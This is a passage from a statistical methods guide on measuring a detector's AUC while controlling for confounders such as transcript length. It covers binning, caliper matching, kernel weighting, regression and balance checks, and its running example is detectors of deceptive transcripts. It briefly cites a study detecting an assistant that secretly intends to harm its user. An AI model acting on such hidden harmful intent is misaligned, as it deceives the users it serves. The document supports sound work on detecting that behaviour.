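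For a predicted risk, the corresponding scale is the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds. The steps from 0.001 to 0.02 and from 0.50 to 0.52 are both about 0.02 wide, but the first multiplies the odds by about 20 and the second barely changes them. In the running example, bins 0.02 wide would put a third of the negatives into the first bin. Above a risk of 0.2, they would spread about 15 positives and 38 negatives over 40 bins, so many of those positives would have no negatives in their bin. The usual caliper is also defined on the logit scale, and *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* gives it as 0.2 standard deviations of the logit of the propensity score.

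### Baseline scores from a fitted model

Length can be measured directly, but predicted risk comes from a fitted model. If the model is trained on the same transcripts it later scores, it can partly memorise their labels. Its scores are then too high for positives and too low for negatives, which distorts the bins.

In this example, overfitting raises every positive's score by 0.1 and lowers every negative's by 0.1:

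| Text | Label | True risk | Overfitted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | Negative | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | Positive | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | Negative | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| E | Positive | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| F | Negative | 0.7 | 0.6 |

When the bins are based on the true risk, they pair A with B, C with D, and E with F. A detector that only reproduces the true risk gives both members of each pair the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. When the bins are based on the overfitted risk, they pair A with D and C with F, and leave B and E alone in one-class bins. In both pairs the negative has the higher true risk, so the same detector has an AUC of 0.

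Overfitting therefore separates the classes, which leaves fewer usable comparisons, and pairs low-risk positives with high-risk negatives. This pairing can make an informative detector look useless if the detector also follows the baseline. With complete memorisation, every positive scores near 1 and every negative near 0, so no comparisons remain.

The remedy is to score each transcript with a model fitted without that transcript's label. The package *stratamatch* does this for medical studies by setting aside some of the untreated people as a pilot set. In its demonstration with 10,000 simulated people, it fits a model to a pilot set of 766, scores the other 9,234, and divides them into 19 strata of 486 at the quantiles of their scores. The rest of the analysis excludes the pilot set. Fogliato and colleagues likewise require the predictions that define their strata to be independent of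 the labels they observe.

A pilot set for a detector test needs both positives and negatives, because the model has to predict the label. Setting aside 20 of 100 positives would raise the standard error of the stratified AUC by about 12%. Cross-fitting avoids this increase by splitting the transcripts into, say, five parts, fitting the model on four, scoring the fifth, and repeating until every part has scores. Transcripts from the same prompt should stay in the same part, since the model can otherwise learn a prompt's label from near-identical transcripts. Each part should also have about the same share of positives, because a part with unusually many leaves fewer for training, and its scores will tend to be too low.

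### Two baselines at once

Researchers who want to hold both length and the number of refusals constant can cross the bins. Five bins for each give 25 cells, but five baselines with five bins each would give 3,125. *stratamatch* warns that strata built by hand from several covariates often vary wildly in size and composition. Desai and Franklin raise a similar concern about comparing more than two treatments, where each person has several propensity scores and stratifying on all of them makes the number of strata grow exponentially.

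Suppose the second baseline is also one standard deviation higher for positives and is unrelated to length within each class. If we cut both at the positives' quintiles, each cell has four positives on average, but the cell with the highest values of both has only about two negatives on average and none in about 13% of samples. With a third baseline of the same kind, the corresponding cell would have 0.8 positives and 0.07 negatives on average.

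A single predicted risk that combines the baselines avoids most of this. With the two baselines above, five bins at the positives' quintiles of risk would each have 20 positives, and the top bin would have about 23 negatives. By the earlier balancing argument, positives and negatives with equal true risk have the same distribution of both baselines. Unlike crossed bins, though, this approach requires the model to combine the baselines correctly. The combined risk also has a higher AUC than length alone (0.84 versus 0.76), so it needs narrower bins to leave equally little signal within each bin.

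Crossing baselines still makes sense when one of them has only a few categories, such as question type. One can then bin length or predicted risk separately within each category, using the same edges for positives and negatives. With three question types and ten bins each, the 100 positives fall into 30 cells. If every cell has plenty of negatives, the average loses little precision.

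## When do caliper matching or regression serve better than bins?

A bin edge can separate two texts of almost the same length. Caliper matching avoids this by choosing negatives separately for each positive. It works best when negatives are sparse at some baseline scores. Regression needs no groups and suits small datasets, but it relies on an assumption about how the detector's score depends on the baseline.

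### Matching within a caliper

Take five positives and eight negatives, with lengths in tokens:

| Positive | Length | Score | Negative | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 210 | 0.28 | N1 | 120 | 0.10 |
| P2 | 390 | 0.40 | N2 | 200 | 0.20 |
| P3 | 420 | 0.55 | N3 | 230 | 0.45 |
| P4 | 610 | 0.65 | N4 | 300 | 0.25 |
| P5 | 900 | 0.95 | N5 | 370 | 0.30 |
| | | | N6 | 405 | 0.50 |
| | | | N7 | 590 | 0.70 |
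| | | | N8 | 640 | 0.60 |

A bin running from 200 to 400 tokens would compare P2 with N2, which is 190 tokens shorter, but not with N6, which is only 15 tokens longer. A caliper of 30 tokens, which allows only matches within 30 tokens of each other in length, would compare P2 with N6 but not with N2.

One common version of the algorithm works like this:

1. Put the positives in order, for example from longest to shortest.
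2. For each positive in turn, find the unused negatives within the caliper.
3. Match the positive with the nearest of them and remove that negative from the pool.
4. If there are none, record the positive as unmatched.

P5 has no negative within 30 tokens, so it stays unmatched. P4 is matched with N7 and P3 with N6. P2 is closer to N6 than to N5, but N6 is already used, so P2 is matched with N5. P1 is matched with N2. The positive has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the matched AUC is 0.75, compared with an overall AUC of 0.70.

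The matching order matters because, if we start with the shortest positive, P2 takes N6 and leaves P3 without a match. If we allow reuse, N6 can match both P2 and P3. We can also compare each positive with every negative inside its caliper. P3 then has one comparison and P1, P2 and P4 have two each, and the average share of negatives outscored is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625.

Matching several negatives to each positive makes the result much more precise. If each of 100 positives has M negatives of its own, a useless detector's AUC has a variance of (M + 2)/(1,200·M). The standard error is 0.050 with one negative per positive, 0.034 with five and 0.032 with ten, and it approaches 0.029 as M grows. The variance with one-to-one matching is therefore three times what it would be with a very large M.

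### Narrow bins first, then wide ones

*Prostate MRI cancer detection rate by deep learning-assisted image quality categorization* (Nakai, Froemming and colleagues, 2025) combined bins with matching to test whether scans with artefacts from rectal gas detected fewer cancers than clear scans. The study matched on age, prostate-specific antigen, earlier biopsy and hospital. It cut age and antigen level into six narrow bins and also into three wide ones.

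In each round, the procedure searched for one clear scan per affected scan, first in the same narrow bins and then, if there was none, in the same wide bins. It never reused a clear scan. A round counted only if every affected scan had a match. The 141 scans with severe artefacts received five matches each, 705 in total. The detection rates, 0.24 and 0.26, did not differ significantly.

Trying narrow bins first is a sensible way to keep more cases, and a detector test could do the same. But discarding incomplete rounds in such a test would waste usable matches, because one very long positive with a single suitable negative would limit every other positive to one match. Letting the number of matches vary avoids this. The positives that need the wide bins will often be the longest, where residual confounding is already worst, so their results are worth reporting separately.

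### Where the usual caliper comes from

*Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* traces the usual caliper of 0.2 standard deviations on the logit scale to a 1973 review by William Cochran and Donald Rubin and a 2011 paper by Peter Austin on optimal caliper widths. Both works concern bias in estimated treatment effects.

A caliper of 0.2 standard deviations is attractive for that purpose because it removes almost 99% of the mean difference in log length in the running example. Suppose a positive's log length is x standard deviations above the negatives' mean. Near that positive, negatives become rarer as length increases, with a density roughly proportional to exp(−xu) at a distance u above it. The negatives within a caliper c are therefore about xc²/3 shorter than the positive on average. Since the positives' average x is m, matching reduces the mean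 difference from m to about mc²/3. With c = 0.2, about 1.3% of the difference remains. Bins 0.4 standard deviations wide reduce the mean difference by about the same amount.

The AUC of length falls much less. Because of the same thinning, about ½ + xc/4 of the nearby negatives are shorter than the positive. Averaging over positives gives length an AUC of about 0.5 + mc/4, which is 0.55 when m = 1 and c = 0.2. Its AUC before matching was 0.76, so the caliper removes only about 80% of the excess over 0.5. With a stronger baseline (m = 2), length would still have an AUC of almost 0.60.

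The table compares calipers with bins cut at the negatives' quantiles in the running example. Each positive is compared with all the negatives inside its caliper.

| Comparison | Bias of the length-only detector | AUC of length itself | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bins | 0.016 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 50 bins | 0.007 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Caliper of 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Caliper of 0.05 | Below 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

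The usual caliper works for a noisy detector but not for one whose scores depend almost entirely on length. A caliper of 0.05 works for both and loses only two or three of the 100 positives. Matching each positive to only its nearest negative would also bring length's AUC close to 0.5, but with a standard error of 0.05.

With 1,900 negatives, matching has only a small advantage over narrow bins. The advantage grows when the highest or lowest bin covers a long, sparse tail. A bin compares all the positives in the tail with whatever negatives are there, whereas caliper matching leaves out a positive if the nearest negative differs too much in baseline score.

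### Comparing only within matched sets

Matching balances the lengths of the positives and negatives, so length can no longer favour one class. But length still affects the scores, so an ordinary AUC calculated from all the matched examples includes this variation as noise when it compares a positive with a negative from a different matched set.

The four pairs above show the effect. Comparing every positive with every matched negative gives 16 comparisons. The positive scores higher in nine of them, so the AUC is 0.56 instead of 0.75. Twelve of the comparisons are between items from different pairs, and the detector ranks only half of those correctly.

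The same thing happens in large samples. The detector in the running example has an AUC of 0.60 at equal length. Its scores average 0.215 higher for positives, and at a fixed length they have a standard deviation of 0.6. Pooling texts of different lengths raises the standard deviation to 1 and lowers the AUC to Φ(0.215/√2) = 0.56.

Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, found that adjusting for the matching variables is essential because unadjusted summaries can be biased. The bias is usually downwards for a detector that works. White and Rapsomaniki (2014), in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, warn that ignoring a covariate that affects the score but is unrelated to disease may underestimate discrimination. Matching makes length such a covariate. A useless detector stays at 0.5 with or without adjustment, so pooling will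 mostly hide real information.

Janes and Pepe also found that matching is often the most efficient way to choose controls using a covariate. This could help researchers choose which transcripts to label when labels are expensive. But matching makes incremental value much harder to estimate, because the matched sample no longer shows how well length alone predicts the label.

The ordinary overall AUC is also harder to recover. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* studies this problem by drawing samples with one control per case from a cohort of 4,377 people. One of its designs matches controls to cases on six categories of predicted risk. To estimate performance in the whole cohort, the analysis has to weight the sampled people to represent it.

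### A simple estimator for matched data

Pepe, Fan and Seymour (2013), in *Estimating the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Studies That Match Controls*, proposed a way to use all the matched cases without this bias. With length as the matching variable, one fits a logistic regression to the matched data:

log odds of being positive = a₀ + a₁ × length + a₂ × score + a₃ × length × score

One then calculates the fitted risk for every case and takes the ordinary AUC of those risks. Length alone can't predict the label in matched data, so it affects the fitted risk only by changing the risk that a given score implies. For example, a score of 0.7 might be unremarkable in a long text but high in a short one. The method relies on Kerr and Pepe's result that the ROC curve of the joint risk equals the covariate-adjusted curve when the covariate is unrelated to the label.

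In 1,000 simulated datasets with 50 cases and 50 matched controls, the average estimate was within 0.005 of the true adjusted AUC in every setting with equal variances. The estimates were about as precise as those from an older, more complicated method. With 20 of each, the average was up to 0.009 too high, probably because the model was fitted and tested on the same few cases.

The method is less suitable when the detector works very differently at different lengths. In an earlier example, high scores indicated deception in short texts and honesty in long ones, and the stratified AUC was 0.50. The product term would let the regression reverse the score for long texts, which would raise the AUC to 0.76. Leaving out the product term prevents that reversal, and Pepe and colleagues also allow for a model without it.

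### Matching, weighting and strata in health records

The largest recent comparison of these methods comes from medicine. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* (2026) used records from four American databases, covering 11.4 million people starting treatment for high blood pressure. It tested nine methods, with around 12,000 covariates in each propensity model. The methods included matching with one, five or 25 comparators, stratification into five or 25 groups, and weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment received.

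The study measured errors using 160 negative controls, which are outcomes that neither treatment should affect more than the other, so any apparent difference is an error. It produced 69,120 estimates in all.

Matching with one or five comparators and two of the three weighting methods kept the largest standardised mean difference below 0.1. Stratification only sometimes kept it that low. Stratification generally gave the most precise estimates but also more false positives, and increasing the number of strata from five to 25 did not significantly change the error rates. This suggests that narrower strata alone would not have fixed the problem, perhaps because some of the errors came from confounders missing from the models.

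The study recommends one-to-one matching and one form of trimmed weighting as defaults, though no method was best everywhere. In earlier simulations by Desai and colleagues, fine strata worked better than matching when fewer than 5% of people were exposed. The two results are compatible because even the smaller treatment groups in the health databases had tens of thousands of patients. Detector tests with few positives are closer to Desai's simulations.

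One-to-one matching was sometimes more precise than matching with several comparators, partly because the larger sets required a different outcome model. A detector test doesn't use an outcome model, so there is less reason to discard extra negatives.

The study also shows how matching can change the population. In one comparison, 25.1% of patients starting metoprolol had a cardiac arrhythmia, against 6.6% of those starting lisinopril. After one-to-one matching, the figures were 13.0% and 13.3%. Matching balanced the groups, but the matched metoprolol patients no longer resembled everyone who took the drug. Similarly, a matched AUC can end up being computed mostly on short transcripts.

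After the study corrected for systematic error with the negative controls, most differences between methods shrank, and stratification was among the methods that missed the fewest real effects. In a detector test, the artificial detector used earlier to choose the number of bins can be the negative control. If its average matched AUC is above 0.50, the caliper is too wide.

### Weighting pairs by closeness

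A caliper gives full weight to a negative just inside the limit and none to one just outside it. Kernel weighting replaces this cut-off with weights that decline gradually as the difference in baseline score grows. The bandwidth sets how quickly the weights decline and takes the place of bin width.

White and Rapsomaniki used this approach for a version of the AUC suited to survival times. They gave each pair of people a weight of

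exp(−λ × difference²)

where the difference is in the part of predicted risk explained by the covariate, such as age. If λ is too small, mismatched pairs bias the result. If it is too large, only a few pairs carry much weight and the variance rises. Values from 1 to 10 seemed reasonable in their data, and they chose 3, which gives a pair differing by half a unit a weight of 0.47.

The data covered 349,137 people in 82 studies of heart disease and stroke. Adjusting for age lowered the AUC in 77 of the studies, by as much as 0.21. Before adjustment, studies with a wider age range tended to have much higher AUCs, but this pattern disappeared afterwards.

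In simulations where the biomarker had no information beyond age, comparing the original scores of nearby pairs left substantial bias. The bias was small only when regression was first used to subtract the part of each score that age predicted, and the pairs were then weighted. Weighting and regression can therefore work well together.

A bandwidth is easier to judge when converted to a bin width. In the running example, suppose we weight each positive's negatives by exp(−d²/(2h²)), where d is the difference in log length and h is the bandwidth. The mean difference in length is then about mh², the same as with a caliper of 1.7h or bins 3.5h wide.

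*Analyzing heterogeneity in biomarker discriminative performance* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a kernel whose weights reach zero at a distance h. It sets h to the covariate's range multiplied by (un)^(−1/3), where n is the total number of people in the sample and u is the highest false positive rate of interest (1 for a full AUC). With 2,000 transcripts and lengths spanning about seven standard deviations, h is about 0.56 standard deviations. For the length-only detector, this bandwidth would leave a bias of about 0.02, similar to using between 10 and 20 bins, so half that bandwidth would be safer.

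With eight times as much data, this formula halves the bandwidth. A noisy detector's bias then falls to about a quarter, a larger drop than the standard error's. For a detector that nearly copies length, the bias would only halve, and the standard error would fall by more. Jiang and colleagues also combine kernels with exact matching by comparing only people in the same category and weighting them by a continuous covariate. Binning length separately within each question type is similar.

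### Regressing the baseline out

Regression removes the baseline's effect from the detector's score. One fits a line that predicts the score from length, subtracts the prediction, and calculates the AUC of the residual. Every positive stays in the analysis. In the running example, this fully removes the effect of length because the length-only detector's score is a linear function of length plus noise.

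*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) used this method to test signals of whether a language model's answer is correct. One signal was the number of hedging expressions, such as "maybe" and "wait", where fewer hedges predicted a correct answer. For Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, this count had an AUC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after the effect of length was removed. Longer answers contained more hedges and were also more often wrong, so the count seems to have added little information beyond length.

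Althoubi also fitted a model to six signals, including length, and the hedging count received a weight close to zero, which supports this reading. But dividing the count by length, instead of regressing length out, left an AUC of 0.611, so the conclusion depends somewhat on how one removes length.

Amram (2026) got a very different result in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*. The detector compares how probable an answer is under two descriptions of its author, such as an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and an ordinary one. It adds up evidence over all the words, so its scores grow with length. Yet regressing length out changed most AUCs by at most 0.01 for single answers and 0.05 for groups of 30. The exception was a comparison between an assistant told to love owls and one with no special instructions, where the AUC for single answers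 fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

Amram still reports the unadjusted scores as the main result, arguing that length is a legitimate signal because the detector isn't told which assistant writes longer answers. That is reasonable if the aim is to identify the author, but the adjusted scores are more relevant to whether the detector uses anything besides length.

### What a regression can miss

A regression removes only the kind of relationship it fits. In an earlier example, honest and deceptive texts had the same average length, but deceptive lengths varied half as much. A detector that gave medium-length texts higher scores had an AUC of 0.70. A straight line fitted to its scores against length would be flat, so subtracting it would leave the AUC at 0.70.

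Althoubi regressed ranks instead of raw values, which allows for curves that only rise or only fall. Vashurin and colleagues had earlier used a straight line and found no improvement from second- or third-degree curves, though they cautioned that a line may be too simple for multi-step reasoning. Ranks are more flexible than a line, but neither would help with the medium-length detector.

Ties can cause another problem for regression. For Gemma-3 12B, the hedging count's AUC fell from 0.467 to 0.148 after Althoubi removed length. At equal length, answers with more hedges may really have been much more likely to be correct. But if most answers contained no hedges, the regression could have produced much of this drop by itself. It would predict more hedges in longer answers, so among answers with none, the longer ones would get lower residuals and look more confident. Length had an AUC of 0.893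 for this model, so ranking answers by length in reverse would give 0.107. In a narrow length bin, answers with equal counts would count as ties.

Regression can also remove real information. If positives are longer and the detector works, a line fitted to both classes attributes part of the difference between them to length. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.76 at equal length and otherwise follows the running example. Regressing out length would lower its AUC to 0.71 with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and to 0.75 with 5% positives. Amram's two classes were of similar size in most comparisons, which makes the small changes there more reassuring.

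Fitting the line to the negatives alone avoids this problem. The older method, which Pepe and colleagues compared with their own, similarly models how scores vary with the covariate among controls. It then expresses each case's score as a percentile among controls with the same covariate value.

### Regression inside bins

Fitting a separate line inside each bin reduces many of these problems. White and Rapsomaniki do this for strata such as sex, regressing the risk score on age within each stratum. Each bin then only needs to be narrow enough for a line to fit well, and the line removes most of the remaining difference in length.

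In the running example with five bins, subtracting a fitted line within each bin would lower the length-only detector's expected AUC from 0.555 to about 0.50. Estimating the slope adds little noise. In the top bin, fitting the line to the 380 negatives adds an error of about 0.01 to an AUC whose standard error is already 0.041.

If the true relationship is curved, a line fitted to the negatives removes everything except the curvature. When the log odds of being positive change steadily across the bin, the bias from smooth curvature shrinks with the fourth power of the bin's width, so halving the width cuts that bias to about a sixteenth. Without regression, halving the width cuts the bias for a noisy detector only to about a quarter.

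A regression can calculate residuals for positives longer than every negative, but only by extending the line to lengths where there are no negatives to check it. Those positives should stay out of the main AUC, as they would with bins or a caliper.

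## How can one check that positives and negatives are balanced within bins?

The quickest check is to treat the baseline as the detector. In a test against length, this means calculating the stratified AUC of length with the same bins and weights. A value near 0.5 means length no longer ranks positives above negatives within bins. *Testing Biased Randomization Assumptions and Quantifying Imperfect Matching and Residual Confounding* (2021) notes that Franklin and colleagues proposed the AUC in 2014 as an alternative to comparing means.

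If the risk rises steadily with length in every bin, length's stratified AUC is also the highest that a detector using only length can reach, as proved earlier.

### Comparing the detector with the baseline

Both AUCs are estimates from the same few positives, so the comparison needs a confidence interval for their difference. A paired bootstrap provides one:

1. Draw a new sample of positives and negatives with replacement. If several transcripts come from one prompt, draw whole prompts.
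2. Sort the new sample into the existing bins, calculate the stratified AUCs of the detector and of length, and subtract the second from the first.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the whole range lies above zero, the detector probably has information beyond length. Using the same resample for both scores matters because a sample with unusually long positives raises both AUCs, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared increase.

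A bin with three negatives will have none in about 5% of resamples, and its positives then drop out of both AUCs. Resampling within each bin and class would prevent this, but a bin with only one negative would then contribute the same negative every time, making the confidence interval too narrow.

The table applies the comparison to the detector from the running example that has an AUC of 0.60 at equal length.

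| Number of bins | Detector | Length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.641 | 0.604 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.612 | 0.542 | 0.070 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.522 | 0.083 |

With 100 positives, the standard error of the difference is between 0.03 and 0.04, so the detector's lead over length is about one standard error with five bins and slightly more than two with 50. The test is strict because it allows for a detector that copies length perfectly. A noisy detector with some real information can easily fail it, so failing doesn't show that a detector is useless.

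### Means, variances and whole distributions

The AUC of length doesn't show how large the remaining differences in length are, or where they occur. Three other measures help. The standardised mean difference in a bin is

(x̄₁ − x̄₀)/s, where s = √((s₁² + s₀²)/2)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the mean lengths of the positives and negatives in the bin, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of length among all positives and all negatives in the dataset. The variance ratio is the variance of length among the bin's positives divided by the variance among its negatives. To compare whole distributions, one can find the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, max |F₁(x) − F₀(x)|, where F₁(x) and F₀(x) are the shares of positives and negatives with length x or less.

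The table gives these measures for two of the five bins cut at the negatives' quintiles, with log length in standard deviations.

| Measure | Top bin (above 0.84) | Fourth bin (0.25 to 0.84) | Perfect balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Variance ratio | 1.83 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Largest gap between distributions | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 |
| AUC of length | 0.645 | 0.549 | 0.5 |

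In the top bin, the mean length is 1.70 for the positives and 1.40 for the negatives, and s is 1, so the standardised difference is 0.30. The variances are 0.40 and 0.22, a ratio of 1.83. The gap is largest at a length of 1.53, which 53% of the positives and 31% of the negatives exceed.

A quantile–quantile plot, which plots each percentile of one class against the same percentile of the other, shows where in a bin the two classes differ. In the top bin, the positives are only 0.07 standard deviations longer than the negatives at the 10th percentile, but 0.30 longer at the median and 0.53 longer at the 90th percentile. This pattern suggests that the imbalance arises because the bin has no upper limit. R-universe's *Assessing Balance* also recommends these plots for finding the region that needs better matching, and suggests reporting the average gap between the distributions, since the largest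 gap can miss some imbalance.

Comparing only means can miss differences in variance. In *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, Austin (2009) matched 2,430 heart attack patients who received statins with 2,430 who did not. The standardised difference in means was at most 0.03 for all 24 covariates. But for six of the 11 continuous covariates, the ratio of the two groups' variances fell outside the range of 0.92 to 1.08 that chance would usually produce. Austin then let the propensity model fit curves for those six, which brought ten of the 11 ratios to between 0.93 and 1.03.

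The same failure can occur in a detector test. In the earlier example where deceptive texts cluster around a medium length, the standardised difference is 0, but the variance ratio of 0.25 shows the imbalance.

### Why the standard deviation should come from the full sample

Hansen (2008), in *The essential role of balance tests in propensity‐matched observational studies*, suggests dividing the difference between positives and negatives by the standard deviation from before matching, which for bins means the full sample's standard deviation. Lengths within the fourth bin have a standard deviation of only 0.17, and dividing by that would turn the harmless difference of 0.03 into a worrying-looking 0.17.

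The difference in length between positives and negatives shouldn't be divided by the bin's own standard deviation, because the detector's noise doesn't shrink when the bin does. A difference of 0.03 moves the length-only detector's average score by 0.024, which is small compared with noise of 0.6. Dividing by the bin's standard deviation would also understate the improvement from narrower bins. Halving the width of a narrow bin cuts the difference to a quarter, but it also halves the standard deviation, so the ratio falls only by half. The ratio matters for a detector that nearly copies length, but the AUC of length already measures that.

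### Where the usual thresholds come from

Many medical researchers treat a standardised difference above 0.1 as a sign of imbalance. Austin says there is no clear consensus on this value, and that the threshold should probably depend on how strongly the covariate predicts the outcome. For two normal distributions of equal spread, a difference of 0.1 means group membership explains 0.25% of the variance and the AUC is 0.528.

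This threshold is too lenient for the running example. By the earlier formula, an average difference d in length raises the length-only detector's AUC by about r·d/(2s√π), where r is 0.8 and s is now the detector's noise of 0.6. A difference of 0.1 adds 0.038, which is more than one standard error. The average difference must be about 0.02 or less to keep the bias below a quarter of the standard error.

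*Using Propensity Scores to Help Design Observational Studies* (Rubin, 2001) is the source of the usual limits on variance ratios. It calls ratios of 1/2 or 2 "far too extreme" and treats 4/5 to 5/4 as acceptable, with means less than half a standard deviation apart. These limits concern when a linear regression can reliably adjust for differences between two groups, and they draw on calculations by Cochran and Rubin from 1973. When the groups' means were a quarter of a standard deviation apart and the variances were equal, regression removed almost exactly 100% of the bias, even when the true relationship was curved. With a variance ratio of 2 and a strongly curved relationship, it could leave four times as much bias as there was before adjustment.

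Rubin's variance limits are a sensible warning sign for detector tests, but nobody derived them for AUCs. His limit on means is far too loose for judging balance within bins.

### The dispute over significance tests

It is better to describe the difference between positives and negatives in each bin than to run a t-test and accept the bin if the difference isn't significant. Austin reviewed 47 medical papers and found only two that reported balance properly. Hansen points out that another 33 failed because they had tested balance instead of describing it.

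Austin repeats two objections to these tests. The first is that their results depend on the number of cases as well as the imbalance. In the top bin of the running example, with 56 positives and 380 negatives, the difference of 0.30 gives a t of 3.4. If we threw away 370 of the negatives at random, t would fall to about 1.8 and the bin would pass, although its positives would still be 0.30 standard deviations longer on average. The second is that balance is a property of the cases at hand, whereas a test is an inference about some larger population they might have come from.

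Hansen and Bowers (2008), in *Covariate Balance in Simple, Stratified and Clustered Comparative Studies*, answer the second objection with a test that needs no larger population. It asks how large the difference would be if chance alone had decided which cases in each stratum received the treatment. For a detector test, one keeps the lengths fixed and shuffles the labels within each bin. If w_k is the weight of bin k, the weighted difference in mean length and its variance under shuffling are

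difference = Σ w_k (x̄₁k − x̄₀k)

variance = Σ w_k² s_k² (1/n1k + 1/n0k)

where s_k² is the variance of length among all cases in the bin. Hansen and Bowers recommend weights that make the test as sensitive as possible. Here the weights should match those of the stratified AUC, since the aim is to measure the imbalance that affects it.

Hansen and Bowers also show that a poor test can raise a false alarm. An earlier analysis of a voter-turnout experiment with about 31,000 people had rejected balance at the 0.0001 level and concluded that the randomisation had gone wrong. Hansen and Bowers accounted for the campaign's assignment of whole households, used a test that remained accurate with hundreds of variables, and got a p-value of 0.53. Similarly, if all the transcripts from a prompt share a label, the shuffling should keep them together.

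### How much imbalance chance produces

Small bins are often unbalanced by chance. Austin gives the variance of a standardised difference between two balanced groups of sizes n1 and n0 as (n1 + n0)/(n1·n0). The table uses this formula to give ranges for bins with 380 negatives, in units of the full sample's standard deviation. Each range would contain about 95% of differences if positives and negatives had the same distribution of length.

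| Positives | Standardised difference, bin 0.59 wide | Standardised difference, open top bin | AUC of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.19 to 0.19 | −0.53 to 0.53 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| 10 | −0.11 to 0.11 | −0.29 to 0.29 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 50 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.14 | 0.41 to 0.59 |

A perfectly balanced bin of ordinary width with only three positives would break the 0.1 rule about 30% of the time. Variance ratios are no more stable: with ten positives and normally distributed lengths, the ratio would often fall below 1/2 or above 2 by chance.

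Austin found the same in real data. For haemoglobin, the chance range was −0.234 to 0.234 with 100 matched pairs and −0.166 to 0.166 with 200. Austin therefore recommends checking whether each difference lies within its chance range, instead of applying a fixed threshold to all of them. In practice, this is a significance test and shares the weakness that small samples pass easily.

Chance imbalance does less harm than residual confounding because it favours positives in some samples and negatives in others, and the standard error of the AUC already includes its effect. You can't tell chance imbalance from confounding in a bin with three positives, but you often can by looking at all the bins together.

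In the running example, with 20 bins cut at the positives' quantiles, the weighted difference in length is about 0.017 and its standard error is about 0.013. A typical 95% interval would therefore run from about −0.01 to 0.04, which rules out a bias of more than about 0.015 for the length-only detector. Such an interval is more useful than a pass or fail in each bin because it shows how much imbalance is consistent with the data.

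### Imbalances that cancel

An average over bins can hide imbalances in opposite directions. In the earlier medium-length example, honest texts have a standard deviation of 1 and deceptive ones 0.5, and we can make two bins by cutting at the shared mean.

| Bin | Positives' mean minus negatives' mean | AUC of length | AUC of a detector that favours medium lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the mean | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
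| Above the mean | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Both averages for length look perfectly balanced, but the detector gets an AUC of 0.70 from length alone. Its scores rise with length in one bin and fall in the other, so the errors in the two bins add up. If its scores had risen with length in both bins, the errors would have cancelled.

One can guard against this by replacing each bin's AUC for length, A, with the larger of A and 1 − A before averaging. In this example the result is 0.70, the correct limit for a detector that uses only length. With few positives per bin, however, chance alone pushes this average well above 0.5. In balanced bins with five positives each, the AUC for length would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.10. One therefore needs to compare the average with the value the same calculation gives after shuffling the labels within bins.

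### Placebo detectors

A made-up detector equal to the baseline plus noise should have a stratified AUC of 0.5. An earlier section used one to choose the number of bins without looking at the real detector's scores. Once the bins are final, those scores can make the placebo more realistic:

1. Using the negatives only, fit a curve that predicts the detector's score from length.
2. Give every transcript, positive or negative, the score that the curve predicts for its length.
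3. Add a prediction error drawn at random from negatives of similar length.
4. Calculate the stratified AUC, then repeat with new errors several hundred times.

The placebo depends on length in the same way as the real detector but contains no other information about the label. The amount by which it exceeds 0.5 is a rough correction for residual confounding. In the running example with 20 bins, the placebo averages about 0.516 and the real detector 0.612. Subtracting 0.016 from 0.612 gives 0.596, close to the true 0.60.

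Running the placebo through the same code as the real detector can also expose mistakes. For example, if someone had sorted positives and negatives into quintiles separately, the placebo would score about 0.81.

The medical counterpart is the negative-control outcome, described earlier. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* (Rekkas, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2023) used 76 of them to check a comparison of blood pressure drugs in three databases. In one database, many of these outcomes seemed to be significantly more common with one of the drugs even after stratification on the propensity score, so some difference between the groups of patients had evidently remained.

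Negative controls can reveal unmeasured confounders because real outcomes may depend on those confounders. A made-up detector can't do this because its scores contain no information about the examples beyond the baseline. A real but trivial score, such as the share of punctuation in a transcript, is closer to a negative control. If its stratified AUC is well above 0.5, the baseline probably misses some difference between positives and negatives.

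### Random bins

Another placebo keeps the detector and shuffles the bin labels among the transcripts, which preserves each bin's size but removes its relation to length. The stratified AUC should then nearly equal the overall AUC, because a positive and a negative from the same random bin are a random pair.

Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, used this check on models that predict patients' sex, age group and self-reported race from tissue images. The models might have been recognising diseases that are more common in some demographic groups, so the study grouped cases by diagnosis text and calculated AUCs within each diagnosis group. It weighted each diagnosis group by its number of cases and left out those with only one class.

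Averaged over organs, the AUC fell by 0.022 for age, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex. When groups were randomly reassigned, the average change was less than 0.001. The small falls therefore came from diagnosis rather than from splitting the data.

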